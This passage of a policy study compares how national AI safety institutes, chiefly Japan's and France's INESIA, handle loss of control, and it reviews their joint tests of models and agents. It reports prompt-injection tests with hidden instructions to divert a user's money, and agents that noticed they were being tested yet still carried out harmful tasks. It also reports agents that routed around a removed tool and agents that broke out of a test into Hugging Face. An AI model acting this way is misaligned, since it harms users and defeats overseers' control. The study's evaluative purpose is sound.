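Loss of control is also part of Japanese policy through the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan launched in 2023 when it held the G7 presidency. The process produced a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The code's list of risks for them to consider includes models that copy themselves or train other models, and both risks also appear in Recital 110 of the EU AI Act.

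Japan's institute describes its creation as a follow-up to the Hiroshima Process, whose code of conduct already listed self-replication as a risk. But the code is addressed to developers and doesn't assign the institute any research. The institute added self-replication to its guide in 2026, where the main stated concern is that copies could use up computing resources and set off unexpected chains of events.

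In October 2025 the institute also published a report on the threats that AI systems pose to society, whereas its earlier guides had dealt with direct effects on users. Gradual dependence on AI belongs among these threats, because no single user experiences it as a malfunction. The institute intended the report as a basis for designing evaluations around such effects. So far, the evaluation guide covers indirect effects of agents where appropriate, but leaves the method for assessing effects on society as a whole to further study.

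In January 2026 the institute published a book on its AI Incident Response System, a framework for handling incidents that arise from risks specific to AI. The framework is built on the assumption that such incidents will sometimes happen, so it emphasises controls that limit the damage and covers the entire AI supply chain. Slides by Nimura, a chief researcher who works on security at the institute, illustrate why agents make this urgent, with examples of agents that carry out tasks of around ten hours and attacks with planted instructions that get past defences at rates between 1% and 33%.

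The guide's new perspective rests on the same reasoning, since prevention will sometimes fail and people must then notice and intervene. This is a good approach to the milder cases on Apollo Research's scale, in which people can still contain the harm. If the wholesaler's agent starts splitting orders, the company can revoke its access and work out with its suppliers what to cancel. An incident plan offers much less protection against an agent that has copied itself to servers the company doesn't control, or one that hides the incident.

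### A small institute with a larger role ahead

The institute had about 30 staff in March 2026, some of them part-time, and estimated that the British institute had about 200. J-AISI says that AI specialists are scarce and that the rules on civil servants' pay and conditions make them harder to recruit. It also says that it is a "virtual organization" whose member bodies have different rules for handling information, and that its several layers of governance make it hard to respond quickly. These are serious handicaps for a body that wants to test unreleased models, because a developer may offer access for only a few weeks and insist on strict secrecy.

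The broad range of guides also reflects a choice of direction. The institute observes that users more easily understand projects that include the use of AI than ones that only go deeper into safety. That is probably true, and a hospital or a robot maker can apply a guide at once. The July 2026 guide to evaluating AI in robotics is an example of this approach. As in Canada and Singapore, though, an institute that follows demand may neglect rarer and more severe risks.

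Japan's AI Act, in full force since September 2025, promotes the development and use of AI and gives the institute some new work. The planned work includes technical support for official investigations under Article 16, for example into deepfakes and copyright infringement. The government's Basic Plan for AI followed in December. In a draft of the plan, the government aimed to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. It also promised in the plan to strengthen the institute fundamentally by roughly doubling its staff at once and having it conduct technical evaluations of AI models.

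A subcommittee of the governing Liberal Democratic Party wanted to go further. In an urgent proposal of December 2025, it recommended using the British institute as the benchmark for Japan's. It wanted developers around the world to ask the Japanese institute to evaluate their most advanced models before release. The institute would rely on partner organisations at first and later do the work itself. The subcommittee's other main goal was to strengthen capacity to evaluate AI cyberattacks and defences.

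By April 2026, expanding the institute was one of six topics in the Cabinet Office's plans for revising the Basic Plan. In the draft revision released in June, the government highlighted the growing risk of cyberattacks that exploit AI and promised closer cooperation with foreign agencies and AI developers, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks*.

Access to models before release would let the institute test for loss of control in time. It already has a cooperation agreement with Anthropic, signed in October 2025. However, its plans concern other risks. It intends to build an environment for third-party testing and use it to evaluate the abuse of frontier AI, and to collect information on AI incidents in connection with cyberattacks. If the new evaluators look only for abuse by people with bad intentions, they could fail to notice that a model they are testing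 resists correction.

### Marks at the four levels

The guides count as part of the Japanese institute's work programme, just as IMDA's advice to companies counts as part of Singapore's. Japan's mark would be "absent" if it were based only on the plans in the status report.

| Level | Mark | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Absent | The AI Act, as the institute summarises it, promotes research and use; the institute's planned support for investigations concerns deepfakes, copyright and similar matters |
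| Founding announcement | Absent | General wording in the institute's account of its founding and roles; the Hiroshima code's entry on self-replication is addressed to developers |
| Work programme | Named | The 2026 evaluation guide's statement that agents may become uncontrollable, with checks on whether people can stop them |
| Published research | Absent | A catalogue of attacks, an evaluation tool and a part in international joint tests; no published test of whether an agent resists control |

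## France's INESIA and national security

France already had public bodies that could test AI systems, so the government grouped four of them as INESIA instead of founding a new one. Clara Chappaz, the minister for AI, announced the group on 31 January 2025. The government created no new legal structure for it, according to Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025), a summary of the economy ministry's press release.

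The four members have different specialities:

- **ANSSI** is the national cybersecurity agency.
- **Inria** is the national research institute for computer science.
- **LNE** is the national measurement and testing laboratory. LNE (2025) had already carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems for language, images and robotics.
- **PEReN** provides data scientists and technical tools to the regulators of digital services.

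The prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security (SGDSN) and the economy ministry's enterprise directorate (DGE) steer INESIA. The SGDSN also oversees one of INESIA's members, ANSSI, which says it answers to the head of the SGDSN.

### An institute without legal status

Because INESIA isn't a legal entity, it can't hire staff, sign contracts or own equipment. If a developer offered it an unreleased model for testing, one of its members or a ministry would have to sign the confidentiality agreement and take responsibility for any leak. The members would also have to agree on what to publish, which could be difficult because one is a security agency and another employs academic researchers.

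The arrangement let INESIA start with experienced staff and without waiting for legislation. But because ministers set it up without a law, they can also redirect or dissolve it without passing one.

In *Pour une Autorité française de l'IA*, the think tank Institut Montaigne proposed a stronger body than INESIA, an authority whose main task would be to evaluate the performance and risks of the most advanced AI. As a first step, France would create an evaluation centre in 2024 that brought together the existing organisations. INESIA closely resembles that centre, but the government has shown no public sign of creating the authority.

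### Systemic risks "in the field of national security"

The government defined INESIA's three missions in Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle's *Faire de la France une puissance de l'IA* (2025), which it issued on 6 February 2025:

- analysing systemic risks in the field of national security;
- supporting the implementation of AI regulation;
- evaluating the performance and dependability of AI models.

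Only the first mission might include loss of control. The EU's AI Act, adopted before INESIA existed, uses "systemic risk" to cover "issues of control" and models that copy themselves. If French officials meant the term in that sense, INESIA would have to study loss of control at least where it threatens national security. But they may have meant threats such as espionage, sabotage and foreign interference, which AI could make worse.

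The wording of the founding texts points towards the second reading. Just above the list of missions, the government refers to "systematic" risks, which suggests that it wasn't using a precise legal term. LNE calls the corresponding mission "securing advanced models", which could just mean protecting them from hackers. The press release cites the Seoul Declaration, which aims for safe, innovative and inclusive AI. The warning about AI that evades human oversight is in a separate statement that ministers issued in Seoul the next day.

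The institute's name is ambiguous because the French word *sécurité* can mean either safety or security. Canada's institute uses it in its French name to translate "safety".

François Bayrou, then prime minister, came closest to discussing control in his foreword. He recalled the novelist Georges Bernanos's attack on obedience and irresponsibility in a civilisation of machines, and hoped that AI would serve people who were "masters of their destiny". This is close to the worry behind passive loss of control, but Bayrou didn't say that people might become unable to take decisions back from AI. He proposed education, public debate and trust as remedies. Elsewhere the government wants to "master" the deployment of AI, meaning that it wants to manage the consequences and avoid a new digital divide.

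So the founding texts don't cover loss of control, even in other words, but they don't exclude it either. An incident in July 2026 showed how the risk can become a matter of national security. OpenAI's agents went beyond the test they were in and broke into Hugging Face, which the French government had listed among the leading AI companies with research or headquarters in France. The agents weren't working for a hostile state or a criminal gang, so a secretariat that looks only for human enemies could overlook such a threat.

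### The roadmap for 2026 and 2027

INESIA had no published plan for its first year. About a year after the launch, it adopted a roadmap with 11 projects, which LeMagIT's *Évaluation des risques de l'IA* (2026) describes. The projects belong to three strands and a set of shared activities:

| Part of the roadmap | Planned work |
|---|---|
| Support for regulation | Evaluation tools for at least 16 national regulators; quarterly briefings on the AI Act; an open-source library for assessing detectors of AI-generated content; security tests for AI products |
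| Systemic risks | Establishing the facts about systemic risks; evaluating systems of AI agents; strengthening France's position in the International Network |
| Performance and reliability | Open competitions on specific evaluation tasks |
| Shared activities | Following new research; annual scientific meetings; software and hardware for evaluations |

The first project on systemic risks is meant to counterbalance the analyses of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which test their models with methods they designed themselves. INESIA's members will select the most relevant research, assess ways to reduce the risks and build test data sets. LeMagIT gives offensive cyber operations, information manipulation and nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical threats as examples of the risks. These examples are the journalist's own, so the omission of loss of control is weak evidence of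 INESIA's intentions.

INESIA plans to study agents in the same way. Its project could cover loss of control, depending on the test data. Ordinary office tasks would test whether an agent books the right train, but not whether it obeys an order to stop.

The security project, SEPIA, is more fully defined. ANSSI has led it since 2025, with Inria, LNE, licensed security-testing centres and the defence ministry's AI agency. They are compiling known attacks on AI products, along with possible defences, and will then develop penetration tests (simulated break-ins) for outside auditors to run. Like the Japanese institute's red teaming, the work will help mainly against outsiders who hijack an agent.

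LeMagIT notes that the roadmap doesn't give public dates for the most important results. Anne Le Hénanff, then minister for AI, said that France was giving itself the means to evaluate and secure "the most advanced systems", but she didn't say which behaviours INESIA would test for.

### Inria's work on agents and evaluation

The French work closest to loss of control comes from Inria, outside INESIA's roadmap. Its policy paper on agents draws on industry surveys and five workshops, with more than 80 participants from across the G7. Inria lists "safety, control, protection, and harm prevention" among the topics.

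Inria's *Agentic AI* warns that an agent's long-term memory can make its behaviour hard to explain. For example, a manager might let a purchasing agent skip an approval in March because of an emergency. If the agent remembers this as a general permission, it may skip another approval in June, and anyone checking only the June records won't find the reason. The paper also warns that unexpected behaviour can spread from one agent to another, making its source harder to identify. People can't reliably correct a system if they don't know which part went wrong. But the paper gives advice on deploying agents successfully, and it doesn't report a test of whether agents resist correction.

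In October 2026 Inria launched a €13.5 million research programme on evaluating the safety and reliability of AI, according to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l'IA* (2026). This is more than the AI Office's €9.08 million tender for technical help with AI safety, which covers a narrower range of work.

At a press conference that autumn, Bruno Sportisse, the head of Inria, said that few experts had expected systemic risks from AI to grow so quickly, according to Alliancy's *L'Inria doit faire de la recherche de très haut niveau dans l'urgence*. Asked which criteria should be used to evaluate models, he referred to the International AI Safety Report, which covers loss of control. He added that France needed its own criteria and test benches so that developers would find it worthwhile to talk to French researchers.

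Sportisse's argument reflects INESIA's weak position. Evaluators may need access to a model's weights, which developers can refuse to share. The AI Office can demand access to models on the European market, but INESIA has to offer developers something they want, which might be good private tests.

INESIA's published results are modest so far. France supplied cybersecurity data sets for an international exercise on testing models in several languages, according to a French foreign ministry text carried by Indiplomacy. No INESIA test of shutdown evasion, deception or self-replication is publicly known.

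### Money and parliamentary scrutiny

INESIA receives support from France 2030, a €54 billion public investment plan. Neither the government nor the four members appear to have published a budget or headcount for the institute itself, so it is hard to tell whether INESIA has added any testing capacity or has mainly given existing work a common name.

France's public audit office, the Cour des comptes (2025), found that the government launched the 2023–2025 phase of the national AI strategy without a prior evaluation, then made large changes to its priorities, budget and timetable as public finances tightened and generative AI needed more money. The finding isn't about INESIA, but INESIA is poorly protected from such changes because it has no legal status and depends on its members' resources.

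Parliament has discussed AI in several hearings, though none had INESIA as its official subject. In April 2026 the parliamentary office for science and technology held one on innovations and their uses (Opecst, *Où va l'IA ?*, 2026). The following month, the National Assembly's defence committee heard the SGDSN's director of international, strategic and technological affairs as part of a series on hybrid warfare (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 71*, 2026). Neither Parliament nor the Cour des comptes has published an assessment of INESIA's resources.

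### The dispute over the Paris summit

France launched INESIA a week before it began hosting a series of events that ended with a meeting of heads of state on 11 February 2025. France called the meeting the Summit for Action on AI and gave more attention to AI's benefits than the British had at their AI Safety Summit at Bletchley.

The government first justified this agenda by the need for trust. Bayrou wrote that AI aroused legitimate fears and that all French people had to help answer them, and he presented INESIA as one way to create trust. The interministerial committee pointed to the economic stakes, citing estimates of productivity gains of 10% to 35% by 2030, depending on the sector. France also wanted governments to deal with effects that people could already see. The side events announced for 11 February included sessions on democracy, the environment, the manipulation of information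 and cybersecurity.

ANSSI's contribution shows what this approach could achieve. In *Sommet pour l'action sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), ANSSI called for an objective account of the risks and for the use of AI in cybersecurity, and reported running a crisis exercise with more than 200 professionals of 20 nationalities. Participants worked through two scenarios in which attackers had compromised an AI system's supply chain, meaning the outside components and services it depends on. Such exercises let companies practise responding to attacks they may soon face.

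French AI safety researchers criticised the summit's agenda for playing down loss of control. The organisers had material on the subject in the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report, which had come out on 29 January.

The government could have asked INESIA, which it was then setting up, to test for loss of control without removing any present harms from the summit's programme. It could fairly reply that the evidence in early 2025 came mostly from laboratories, while fraud and cyberattacks were already hurting people, but a shortage of evidence is also a reason to run tests. INESIA had the right members for this work. LNE could measure how often a model evades shutdown, Inria could study why, and ANSSI could check whether the safeguards hold.

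Control of AI has since become more prominent in French debate. *Révolution des technologies de l'intelligence artificielle à l'horizon 2035* (Barichella, 2026), a study for the think tank Institut Jacques Delors, examines how regulation and limits could keep AI under human control. President Emmanuel Macron also invited researchers, practitioners and business leaders to a meeting on AI security at the Élysée on 9 November 2026, according to Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026). The invitation shows presidential interest in the subject but doesn't change INESIA's missions.

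### Cooperation with Germany

Germany appears to have a comparable institute. The French and German governments agreed in Bonn on 17 July 2026 that their bodies for evaluating the most advanced AI models would cooperate more closely. Alliancy's *La France et l'Allemagne coordonnent l'évaluation des modèles d'IA* (2026) lists a "German AI Safety and Security Institute" among the participants, but doesn't describe its staff or powers.

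The two governments also want to strengthen the AI Office's expertise. This could let INESIA contribute to work on loss of control, since the Office already has to supervise that risk. However, the governments' declaration doesn't specify projects or funding.

### Marks at the four levels

| Level | Mark | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Absent | No separate legal structure, and no law setting out INESIA's tasks has come to light |
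| Founding announcement | Absent | Systemic risks only "in the field of national security", with no mention of AI that evades or resists control |
| Work programme | Absent | Projects on systemic risks and agents, but nothing on evading oversight, deception or self-replication in LeMagIT's account |
| Published research | Absent | Cybersecurity data for a joint test; Inria's paper on agents is a member's own work and gives advice on deployment |

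## Why the remits differ

When the six bodies took up their roles, only two had loss of control in their founding texts. South Korea named it when it launched its institute, and the law behind the EU AI Office described it without using the term. By 2026, all of them except the French body had included it in their work programmes.

| Body | Host | Role began | Founding text or law | Current programme or rules |
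|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Regulator | May 2024 | Covered under other words | Named |
| South Korea | State research laboratory | November 2024 | Named | Covered under other words |
| Canada | Industry ministry | November 2024 | Absent | Named |
| Japan | IT promotion agency | February 2024 | Absent | Named |
| Singapore | University centre | May 2024 | Absent | Covered under other words |
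| France | Defence secretariat and economy ministry | January 2025 | Absent | Absent |

This section explains why so few governments started with the risk of loss of control, and why most of their institutes took it up later.

Researchers have described the institutes more than they have explained them. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) treats the question of why the institutes emerged as out of scope. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a Centre for Future Generations brief from autumn 2024, draws on interviews with institute staff and other researchers, but lists the reasons for the institutes' goals among its unanswered questions. Researchers on *The politics of AI governance*, a project at Cambridge's Bennett School, are studying why AI policy in general differs between countries.

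### The host body

A new institute takes over staff, contacts and habits from its host, so its remit reflects the host's earlier work to some extent. Singapore's centre already worked on digital trust when it became a safety institute, and most of its topics still fall under digital trust. Japan's institute, which is part of an agency that promotes information technology, writes guides for companies. Araujo and colleagues noted in 2024 that the institute had ruled out doing its own research and development and planned to use other institutes' evaluations.

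But the host seems to influence the type of work an institute does more than the subjects it covers. A guide can cover agents that escape control as well as it can cover bias, and Japan's has done both since July 2026, although the institute's host hasn't changed. The host also doesn't easily explain the difference between Britain and Canada. Both institutes belong to ministries for science and innovation, but by May 2024 Britain's had tested whether models could act autonomously "in ways that might be difficult for humans to control". Canada announced its institute six months later and didn't mention the subject in the announcement.

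A government's existing view of AI may also shape its choice of host. France gave a defence secretariat a leading role in INESIA, which suggests that ministers saw AI partly as a security problem before they wrote the missions. South Korea separated AI safety from security. According to CSIS's *AI Security Strategy and South Korea's Challenges*, the AI Basic Act excludes defence and national security, and the intelligence service coordinates work on AI threats to the state. The safety institute mainly handles ethical and safety risks in the private sector. This division explains why Korea's institute isn't a security body, but not why South Korea assigned loss of control to safety while France assigned it to neither safety nor security.

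Differences in money and staff do not seem to explain why some remits include loss of control and others do not. Korea's institute named the risk when it had eight seconded staff, while Canada's left it out despite having C$50 million. Araujo and colleagues doubted that the EU or Canada would do frontier evaluations, given their limited resources, talent and access to AI companies. Such limits affect how many tests an institute can run, but they do not prevent it from including a risk in its remit.

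### The legal basis

The AI Office enforces a law that describes the risk of loss of control, so a new director with other interests can't drop the subject. This is the clearest link between a cause and a remit among the six cases, but a law doesn't explain the other five remits. South Korea, for example, named loss of control a month before parliament passed the AI Basic Act, and the Act left it out.

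Japan also has an AI law, which *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) uses as an example of a statute without coercive enforcement. The act authorises national planning and support for research, and ministries supply the working detail through guidance, as IGCC's *For the Future of AI Governance, Look to Asia* explains. This helps explain how Japan's institute could add control to its guide without waiting for parliament. Singapore also relies on non-binding frameworks, such as IMDA's advice on agents, alongside laws for particular sectors.

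The EU AI Office has loss of control in its remit because of what negotiators put in the AI Act. The EU began designing its AI regulator in 2021, long before the Bletchley summit, and the Bletchley phrase in Recital 110 almost certainly entered the text later, during the negotiations. According to the Centre for Future Generations, the Commission gave the Office the duties of a safety institute only when governments announced the international network. The Office would therefore probably have loss of control in its remit even if nobody had ever called it a safety institute.

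### The summits

Founding dates only partly explain why some institutes' founding texts include loss of control and others don't. Governments at Bletchley discussed whether people could keep control of AI, but by the Paris summit in February 2025 the emphasis was on its benefits, so one would expect the earlier institutes to name the risk and the later ones to omit it. France fits this pattern, but the Asian institutes don't. Japan's institute opened three months after Bletchley and Singapore's took up its role on the day of the Seoul ministerial statement, yet neither named the risk. Canada and South Korea then launched theirs two weeks apart with different wording.

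Attending the Bletchley summit did not ensure that a country would include loss of control in its institute's remit. Hemmadi (2024) reports in *Canada just launched its own AI safety institute* that François-Philippe Champagne, Canada's innovation minister, first signalled his interest in a Canadian institute in an interview at Bletchley. His government's announcement a year later did not mention loss of control.

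Hosting a summit fits the evidence somewhat better as an explanation. Britain hosted the Bletchley summit, and its institute tested for autonomy that people might find hard to control. South Korea co-hosted the Seoul summit, and its institute's programme follows the Seoul ministers' wording on deception and self-replication. France hosted the Paris summit and put more weight on innovation. Hosting could plausibly have this effect, because officials who negotiate a declaration for months learn its vocabulary and may reuse it. But nobody has documented this, and Japan fits poorly, because it led the Hiroshima AI Process but its institute didn't take up the Hiroshima code's warning about self-replication until 2026.

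The institutes' own accounts of their origins call for some caution. In mid-2025, AISI Japan's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (2025) presented Japan's institute as the result of both the Hiroshima Process and the British summit. A year later, the updated slides (2026) credit only the Hiroshima Process and no longer include the British summit in the timeline. Araujo and colleagues, writing much closer to the events, thought the British process had heavily influenced the Japanese institute. The change may have been made only to simplify the slide, but it also makes the institute look more like a Japanese initiative.

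Whether a remit covers loss of control seems to depend more on when the document was written than on when the institute was founded. The texts that brought control into the Japanese and Singaporean programmes both date from 2026, and both are about agents. A company that gives software access to its ordering system has an immediate reason to ask whether it can stop that software, which it didn't have with a chatbot. This is probably the main reason institutes with different hosts and laws have moved towards including control.

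Canada is a less clear case. CIFAR named the loss of human control in 2026, but by late 2025 the industry ministry's notes for Parliament no longer described alignment as a source of risk. Between the ministry's earlier note and the later one, a new prime minister had taken office and the government had turned towards AI adoption.

### Safety as a means to adoption

Ministers and directors have said more about this motive than about any other. In explaining the Canadian institute, Champagne said that "users of AI need to feel that this new technology is safe and secure". According to Hemmadi, Champagne reasoned that trust would encourage adoption, which would raise productivity.

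In October 2024, South Korea's science ministry set three core goals for its institute, one of which was to help domestic AI companies ensure safety, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November*. The minister, Yoo Sang-im, called the next one to two years a "golden time" for the country to become a leader in AI. He was speaking about digital policy in general, at a meeting that also approved a cloud computing plan, so his remark is better evidence of the setting in which officials designed the institute than of the institute's purpose.

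Japan's institute, J-AISI, says it will use AI safety to "drive innovation in the use of AI". In June 2025 its director, Akiko Murakami, gave a talk with a subtitle about reconciling safety with innovation (Murakami, 2025, *生成AIの社会的影響について*). Tsuruoka (2025), an economy ministry official, was blunter that October, presenting AI safety together with the competitiveness of Japan's AI industry in *日本のAI産業競争力確保とAIセーフティ*. He argued that Japan had missed its chance in the internet revolution and now had a "digital deficit" of ¥6.7 trillion, which would probably grow if the country relied entirely on foreign AI. The ministry's programme to support Japanese developers of generative AI started in February 2024, the month the institute opened.

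Almost all the governments wanted to promote AI adoption, so that aim can't explain why their remits differ, though there is no reason to doubt it was sincere. South Korea wanted adoption and exports at least as much as Canada did, but it named loss of control in its institute's remit. The Centre for Future Generations found that the EU AI Office, like Singapore's centre, has to balance safety against innovation and adoption. Yet the EU has the strictest rules on loss of control of the six.

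Industrial policy is better at explaining which examples governments chose. A minister who wants businesses to buy AI will talk about fraud and privacy, because customers already worry about them. Companies may also press for a focus on such risks. Melika Carroll of Cohere, a Toronto AI developer, told Hemmadi that Canada's institute should focus on "real-world risk and applications". Testing takes time and money, she argued, so start-ups would be more likely to take part if the tests covered issues their customers care about, such as privacy, security and bias.

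Industry doesn't always want a broad remit, though. Germany decided in June 2026 to create an institute, and the digital industry association Bitkom wants it to concentrate on the threats that frontier models pose to national security and technological sovereignty. Researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence instead asked for a broader remit that includes privacy, ethics and the use of AI at work, according to *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026). Bitkom and Cohere may differ because Cohere expected to submit its own products for testing, while few of Bitkom's members build frontier models, so a narrow institute would leave most of them alone.

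### Scientists who worry about catastrophic risk

Yoshua Bengio was involved in three of the six cases, so comparing them helps test whether his influence explains the differences. He advised the government in Canada, helped write the Singapore Consensus, and helped draft the EU's Code of Practice. Of the three, only the Code led to a commitment by companies to assess loss of control.

His views were much the same in all three places, but he had more control over the text in some than in others. He had more influence over the remit by drafting the rules than by being close to a minister. Unequal knowledge of the science can't explain the differences either, because all six governments have nominees on the panel that advises Bengio and colleagues.

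Canada's wording also suggests more of a decision than the government had made. On launch day a senior official told Hemmadi that Ottawa was still working out which kinds of risks the institute would test for. Elissa Strome, who runs the national AI strategy at CIFAR, said that bias and disinformation needed urgent work but that the institute "can't ignore" existential risks. The government seems to have picked familiar examples for a press release before it had settled the institute's programme. CIFAR's open competition then gave scientists, including Bengio, a way to bring loss of control into the research.

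In South Korea the influence, if there was any, came from less famous people. Two of the Software Policy & Research Institute researchers who had already counted escape from control among the main AI risks later worked at the safety institute, but it isn't clear whether they had joined by the launch.

Officials also visited institutes in Britain, the United States and Japan before they settled the plan. The British institute was already testing autonomy by then, so they may have got the idea of including loss of control there. However, The Asia Business Daily's mid-October account of the plan mentions deepfakes but not loss of control, which appeared at the launch six weeks later. The ministry was still recruiting a director in October, so Kim Myung-joo's arrival in that post might explain the change, or the launch press release may have been more detailed. No published draft shows who added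 the reference to loss of control.

The directors' backgrounds loosely fit this explanation. Murakami joined IBM's research laboratory in Tokyo in 1999 and moved to an insurer in 2021, where she became chief data officer. Someone with that career is likely to ask what companies will use. But her institute added a perspective on controlling agents.

### Safety, security and *sécurité*

Some of the apparent difference between the remits could come from translation, since the *sécurité* in INESIA's name can mean either safety or security. Institut Montaigne avoided this ambiguity in January 2024 by calling the British and American bodies institutes of *sûreté*. The French government's choice of *sécurité* a year later could reflect the defence secretariat's role, but Canada's institute also has *sécurité* in its French name, and no defence body runs it.

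The ambiguity causes mistakes in English too. *IA Safety* (Stefanello, 2025), an English essay by a French engineer, calls the Bletchley meeting the "AI Security Summit". Anyone who searched English versions of French texts for "AI safety" could miss relevant passages and conclude that France cared only about hacking and espionage.

Safety and security are harder to confuse in the Asian cases. Japan's institute writes the English word "safety" in Japanese script (セーフティ), Korean has separate words for safety (안전) and computer security (보안), and Singapore's institute publishes in English. Even so, J-AISI still has no consistent definition of "AI security", so it has held four meetings with outside experts since February 2025 to clarify what the term covers.

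The French texts that founded INESIA don't describe AI that deceives people or resists shutdown. Translation can't explain this gap, because such a description would be recognisable in any language, whichever word for safety is in the title.

### Causes that occur together

France and the EU have the most sharply different remits, but comparing them does little to show which cause matters, because they differ in several ways at once. INESIA is led partly by a defence secretariat, has no law of its own, and was founded just before the Paris summit by a government eager to promote AI. Any of these could explain why its remit omits loss of control. The AI Office has a law, enforcement powers and a code that Bengio helped to write, any of which could explain why its remit includes it.

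Canada and South Korea make a more informative comparison because they have more in common. Both institutes opened in November 2024 without regulatory powers, under governments that wanted wider use of AI, so founding date and the wish for adoption are poor explanations for the difference between them. But they still differ in at least three relevant ways: South Korea chose a research laboratory as host, had recently hosted a summit, and may have had different people working on the text. A comparison of only two institutes can't show which of these differences mattered.

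Five causes that are each either present or absent can combine in 32 ways, and six institutes can show at most six of those combinations, so more careful analysis of the same cases wouldn't establish why the remits differ. Drafts of the founding texts would help more, especially if they showed who added or removed a reference to control.

On the present evidence, the law convincingly explains the EU's remit, and the spread of AI agents is a good explanation for the later changes in Japan and Singapore. Who drafted the text is the most promising explanation for the remaining differences, but the evidence for this is Bengio's three roles and a gap in the Korean record. The host body explains a good deal about how an institute works, but much less about whether it covers loss of control.

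Germany may soon provide a seventh case. Its National Security Council decided to create the institute, which gained wider public attention during a debate about whether criminals or hostile states could use Anthropic's Claude Mythos to attack the financial system. If the sponsoring body matters most, the German remit should concentrate on misuse by criminals and hostile states. But the government was still settling the remit in September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face without any hostile state or criminal directing them. If incidents like that now shape remits more than the sponsoring body does, the German remit should include loss of control from the start.

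## Whether naming loss of control changes the research

If an institute's remit names loss of control, its director can cite the remit to ask for money and staff, and to justify spending six months on a test of shutdown evasion. If such arguments work, institutes that name the risk should do more research on it than the others. Alternatively, research may depend on expertise and access, with staff testing what they know how to measure on the models they can get. In that case, an institute full of language specialists will test languages whatever its founding text lists.

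The best evidence comes from the institutes' joint tests, because members of the International Network worked on the same task with different remits. If naming loss of control changes the research, the members that name it should have steered these tests towards it, or at least addressed it in their own part.

### The first two joint tests

In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) used the published reports to work out what each member did in the Network's three joint tests. They found no later published test.

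The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first one, a pilot in November 2024. Their report names only those three institutes, so it isn't clear what the other members contributed. The report includes results in Swahili and Yoruba, but Adan and colleagues found no documented African role in analysing them.

All six bodies took part in the second test, in February 2025, along with the institutes of Australia, Kenya and the United Kingdom. Singapore ran Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu, according to *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026). The full set of 699 prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules).

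Human reviewers found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average, and 73.7% of the other's. Answers were generally slightly worse in other languages than in English, and protection against jailbreaking was the weakest. A third model, which also graded the answers, disagreed with the human reviewers in 18.9% of Japanese cases and 15.0% of Telugu ones, often because it accepted an answer that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information.

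None of this is about loss of control. A chatbot that explains money laundering to anyone who asks is doing what its user wants.

### The joint test of agents

The third test, in July 2025, had the same nine participants and was the Network's largest up to then. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* that its main purpose was to improve methods for testing agents. Singapore led the work on data leaks and fraud, and the United Kingdom led the work on cybersecurity.

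Singapore gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. In some tasks the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. In others the request was innocent, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. A third group had innocent requests that an agent could easily mishandle, such as posting a batch of tweets when one contained a password.

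The larger agent behaved safely in 33% to 57% of tasks, depending on the language, with an average of 46%. The smaller one did so in 14% to 35%, with an average of 23%. These rates are well below those of the chat models in February, although the models and tasks were different. The figures are rough, because each comes from a single run and a difference of two percentage points is about three tasks. One of the two models used as judges disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 36% of cases and the other in 23% to 41%, usually by being too lenient.

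Agents sometimes looked safe because they were incompetent. Canada's reviewers found that agents working in Farsi often began a harmful task but couldn't finish it because they failed to operate the translated tools. The reviewers expected agents to become less safe in Farsi as they got better at the language.

For the cybersecurity part, the United Kingdom, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two other models on 119 hacking puzzles, in which an agent must find a hidden piece of text. In the runs used as a baseline for comparing prompts, Model E solved 67.5% of the easier set and 10.5% of the harder one, while Model F solved 56.5% and 8.2%.

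The three teams also varied the prompts, the tools and the amount of text an agent could process, mostly with little effect. Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, was one of the few settings that mattered, but Seah and colleagues contradict themselves about it. Their statistical analysis shows Model E getting worse at higher temperatures, but they attribute the decline to Model F in their summary.

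### Results that bear on control

Some agents showed signs of recognising that they were in a test. In the English version of Singapore's tasks, reviewers counted at least two such cases for the larger agent and five for the smaller one. One agent, told to invent an identity and apply for an American social security number, complied and remarked that it was "crucial to use such simulations responsibly and ethically".

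In these cases, the agents carried out harmful tasks while apparently treating them as unreal. Seah and colleagues blame much of this on crudely simulated tools. Recognising a test may also have the opposite effect, leading a model to behave well only while people are watching.

In the hacking puzzles, testers removed one of the agents' main tools but left it listed in the instructions. The agents often worked around this, for instance by running the missing type of command from inside a Python script. An agent would need the same skill to escape a restriction. But nobody had forbidden the workaround, so the result is evidence of ability, not of willingness to defy an operator.

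The teams also measured task adherence, meaning whether an agent follows its instructions and works on the task as expected. In failed runs, Model F adhered to the task only about 20% to 45% of the time, while Model E did so at least 50% of the time. The records suggest that this reflects weak models rather than a control problem. With the standard prompt, Model F gave up in about 40% of its failed runs. Model E got stuck repeating nearly the same reasoning in 55.3% of all its runs, and in one of them it repeatedly wrote that it was giving up.

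No agent in these tasks received an order to stop, had a monitor to deceive or faced retraining. The agents therefore had little chance to show whether they would resist control.

### How members divided the work

The way the institutes divided the work matched their languages and software more closely than their remits. Singapore ran most of the tests of leaks and fraud on its own platform, Moonshot. Canada translated and reviewed the Farsi tasks, and Japan the Japanese ones. Adan and colleagues found no record that Canada or Kenya ran a model in any of the three joint tests. They couldn't tell whether Canada, a rich country with plenty of AI researchers, had chosen this role.

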